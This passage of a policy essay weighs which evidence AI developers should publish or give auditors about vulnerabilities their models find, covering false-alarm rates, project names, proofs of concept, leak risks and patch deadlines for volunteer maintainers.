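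| **Precision from a random audit** | Most of the candidates are real | None, if the auditor publishes only totals | The public, with the sample itself going to an auditor |
| **Attempts and cost, including failures** | The model finds flaws reliably and cheaply | Slight, since attackers learn what a search costs | The public |
| **Human hours at each stage** | The model works without help | None | The public |
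| **Baselines on patched code** | The model is better than other tools | None, since the flaws have patches | The public |
| **Project names** | The flaws affect a wide range of important software | Small for large products, possibly serious for small projects | The public for large products, an auditor for the rest |
| **Proofs of concept** | A particular flaw is real | Severe, since they may be most of an attack | The maintainer alone, apart from any that an auditor needs for the sample |

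Five of the seven items could go to the public straight away. Anthropic has published the first of them, though its total probably still includes duplicates, and it has given the cost of a few searches. When it published the full $20,000 cost of the OpenBSD search, it showed attackers roughly what a similar search might cost them, and it evidently considered that acceptable. It would be hard to argue that publishing the number of searches that found nothing is more dangerous.

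Severity ratings also belong partly in the public column. Garrity objected that the ledger gives ratings without the metrics behind them. Security teams commonly use CVSS, which calculates a score from answers to set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to click on something. Publishing these answers without the project's name would be of little use to an attacker, but it would help outsiders find out why Claude rates flaws higher than maintainers do. Claude might, for example, keep answering that no account is needed when one is.

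### Project names and attackers

People disagree most about whether to name the affected project. In an FAQ published in 2019 and later updated, Google Project Zero argues that announcing a flaw in something like the Android media server tells attackers nothing useful, because all complex software contains vulnerabilities. This is convincing for large products such as browsers and operating systems, since attackers already assume these have undiscovered flaws and were looking for them long before any report was announced.

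The argument works less well for small projects. In the discussion thread *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw pointed out that a small or stable open-source project might make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. An attacker who knows that somebody has reported a flaw can watch those changes, easily spot the fix, and try to exploit the flaw before users install the update.

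AI strengthens this objection because a model can examine a handful of changes in minutes, so the attacker needs less skill than before. It also weakens the objection, because a well-funded attacker could have a model examine every change to thousands of projects and would then gain little from knowing the project's name. The name is most useful to attackers who can afford to watch only a few projects, and there are probably many of them.

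A sensible rule would treat large products and small projects differently. Anthropic has already announced that it found flaws in every major operating system and browser. Listing those products, with the number of reports sent for each, would tell attackers very little more, and it would let outsiders ask the vendors whether they had received the reports. The entries on Project Zero's tracker are a reasonable compromise for these products, since they use broad labels such as "Image Codecs" and don't identify a file or function. For small projects, an auditor could check the names privately and publish a breakdown by type of software.

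The same difference in scale limits Project Zero's argument that publishing a few unfixed flaws doesn't noticeably help attackers. The team reasons partly that each flaw is usually only one piece of an attack, but evidence about a few flaws doesn't show that publishing thousands would be safe. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 flaws without a patch out of 2,131, or 4.5%. Anthropic had more than 4,400 reported flaws without a known patch in November. Many had not yet reached their deadlines, but if Anthropic enforced those deadlines strictly, it could publish far more unfixed flaws in one year than Project Zero had in eleven.

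### Reviewers' time and the risk of leaks

Audits take time that reviewers could spend on dangerous flaws, but only one row of the table, the random sample, needs skilled reviewers. At the firms' recent pace, a sample of 380 would take them about three weeks. Run counts, costs and the times of staff messages come from computer records and can be compiled without reproducing any flaws.

A stronger objection to giving auditors unpublished findings is that the findings could leak. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its unpublished reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who gets included. An auditor who receives details of several hundred unpatched flaws would be an attractive target for spies and criminals.

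Two changes would reduce that risk. The auditors could work on the developer's machines, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic, so that no copies leave the company. The developer could also show them only the sampled findings, about 1% of the unreviewed candidates. The six firms that Anthropic pays handle such reports every day, so they could do the work with even less risk, but some readers would doubt their result. To address both concerns, an auditor could draw the sample, send it to two of the firms without telling either what the other had decided, and check the cases where they disagreed.

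### Deadlines and volunteers

Volunteers maintain a lot of important open-source software. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure windows* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warns that under Project Zero's new policy maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix each bug her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

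The tracker supports her. The Linux kernel, the font library FreeType and the image library libheif together closed ten reports, the slowest in 31 days. FreeType closed all four of its reports within four days. The other 47 closed reports went to companies such as Apple, Samsung and Adobe, which closed only 10 of them within 30 days. The table omits slow cases that are still open, so the companies' real record is probably worse. On this evidence, a 30-day deadline will be harder for large companies to meet than for volunteers.

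However, ten reports in ten months is a light load, and Project Zero says it sends only bugs with a demonstrated effect on security. Volunteers who receive AI-generated reports from many people can find it impossible to meet a deadline that would be easy for a single report. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of such reports to the projects he works on. Under a 45-day deadline, curl would have had to handle its 45 reports from OSS Scanner at a rate of one a day, on top of the reports it was already getting from everyone else.

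Vendors that Project Zero consulted had a related complaint that a strict deadline could push them to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones that had no deadline. If every finder adopted a 30-day rule, it would reduce this problem because all the reports would have similar deadlines, but the total amount of work would stay the same. Anthropic promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, which is probably more useful to a volunteer than two more weeks for each one.

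Outsiders can get better evidence without settling the dispute over disclosure deadlines. Developers can publish a false alarm rate or a record of human hours whatever the deadline is, and this requires no work from maintainers. If critics ask for those figures first, they can test most of a developer's claims without making volunteers work faster. A shorter deadline mainly helps outsiders confirm individual flaws, and only those the developer has already reported.

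### Proposals for common rules

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie propose mandatory publication of overall performance figures, funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, and internationally coordinated frameworks for independent audits.

Mandatory figures seem the most promising of the three, because they would take little effort and developers could produce them without waiting for patches. Schneier and Lie don't specify which figures they mean, and the definitions would matter a great deal. The precision of the 45 scanner reports on curl is 91% if every real problem counts and 11% if only accepted vulnerabilities do. A developer that could choose its own definition would choose the first, so a useful rule would require both numbers. It would also require the developer to say who judged the reports and how it selected them, and to give the number of unjudged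 candidates so that readers don't apply the rate to them.

Funded access would let researchers run tests that the developer hadn't thought of or hadn't wanted. Schneier and Lie particularly want access for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control. Anthropic's October programme partly meets this need. According to CNA, researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply for its defensive tier, but only organisations can apply for its penetration-testing tier. A university might qualify for the latter, but an independent critic probably wouldn't. Researchers would also need the right to publish unfavourable results.

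An international audit framework would take the longest to agree on. Schneier and Lie expect regulation to need a long consultation and propose more openness as the simpler step for now. Developers could start with an audit under rules they publish in advance, and regulators could later adopt whatever worked.

Official work in 2026 has focused on handling the growing number of flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on cybersecurity policy, reported in June that a proposed amendment to the American defence budget law would place the CVE programme under the cyber defence agency CISA, create a 15-member board to set the programme's priorities, and require CISA and NIST to write a joint plan for modernising it. In July *Policy Pulse* reported the launch of Akrites, an effort to handle the volume of disclosures that AI now produces.

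A modernised CVE programme could make outside counts much more reliable with little extra effort by requiring every record to name the finder, the AI model used and the date of the report. But a CVE record exists only for a flaw that somebody has accepted as real, so even perfect records would leave out false alarms. Outsiders depend on the developer, or on an auditor with access to the developer's candidate flaws, for information about those.
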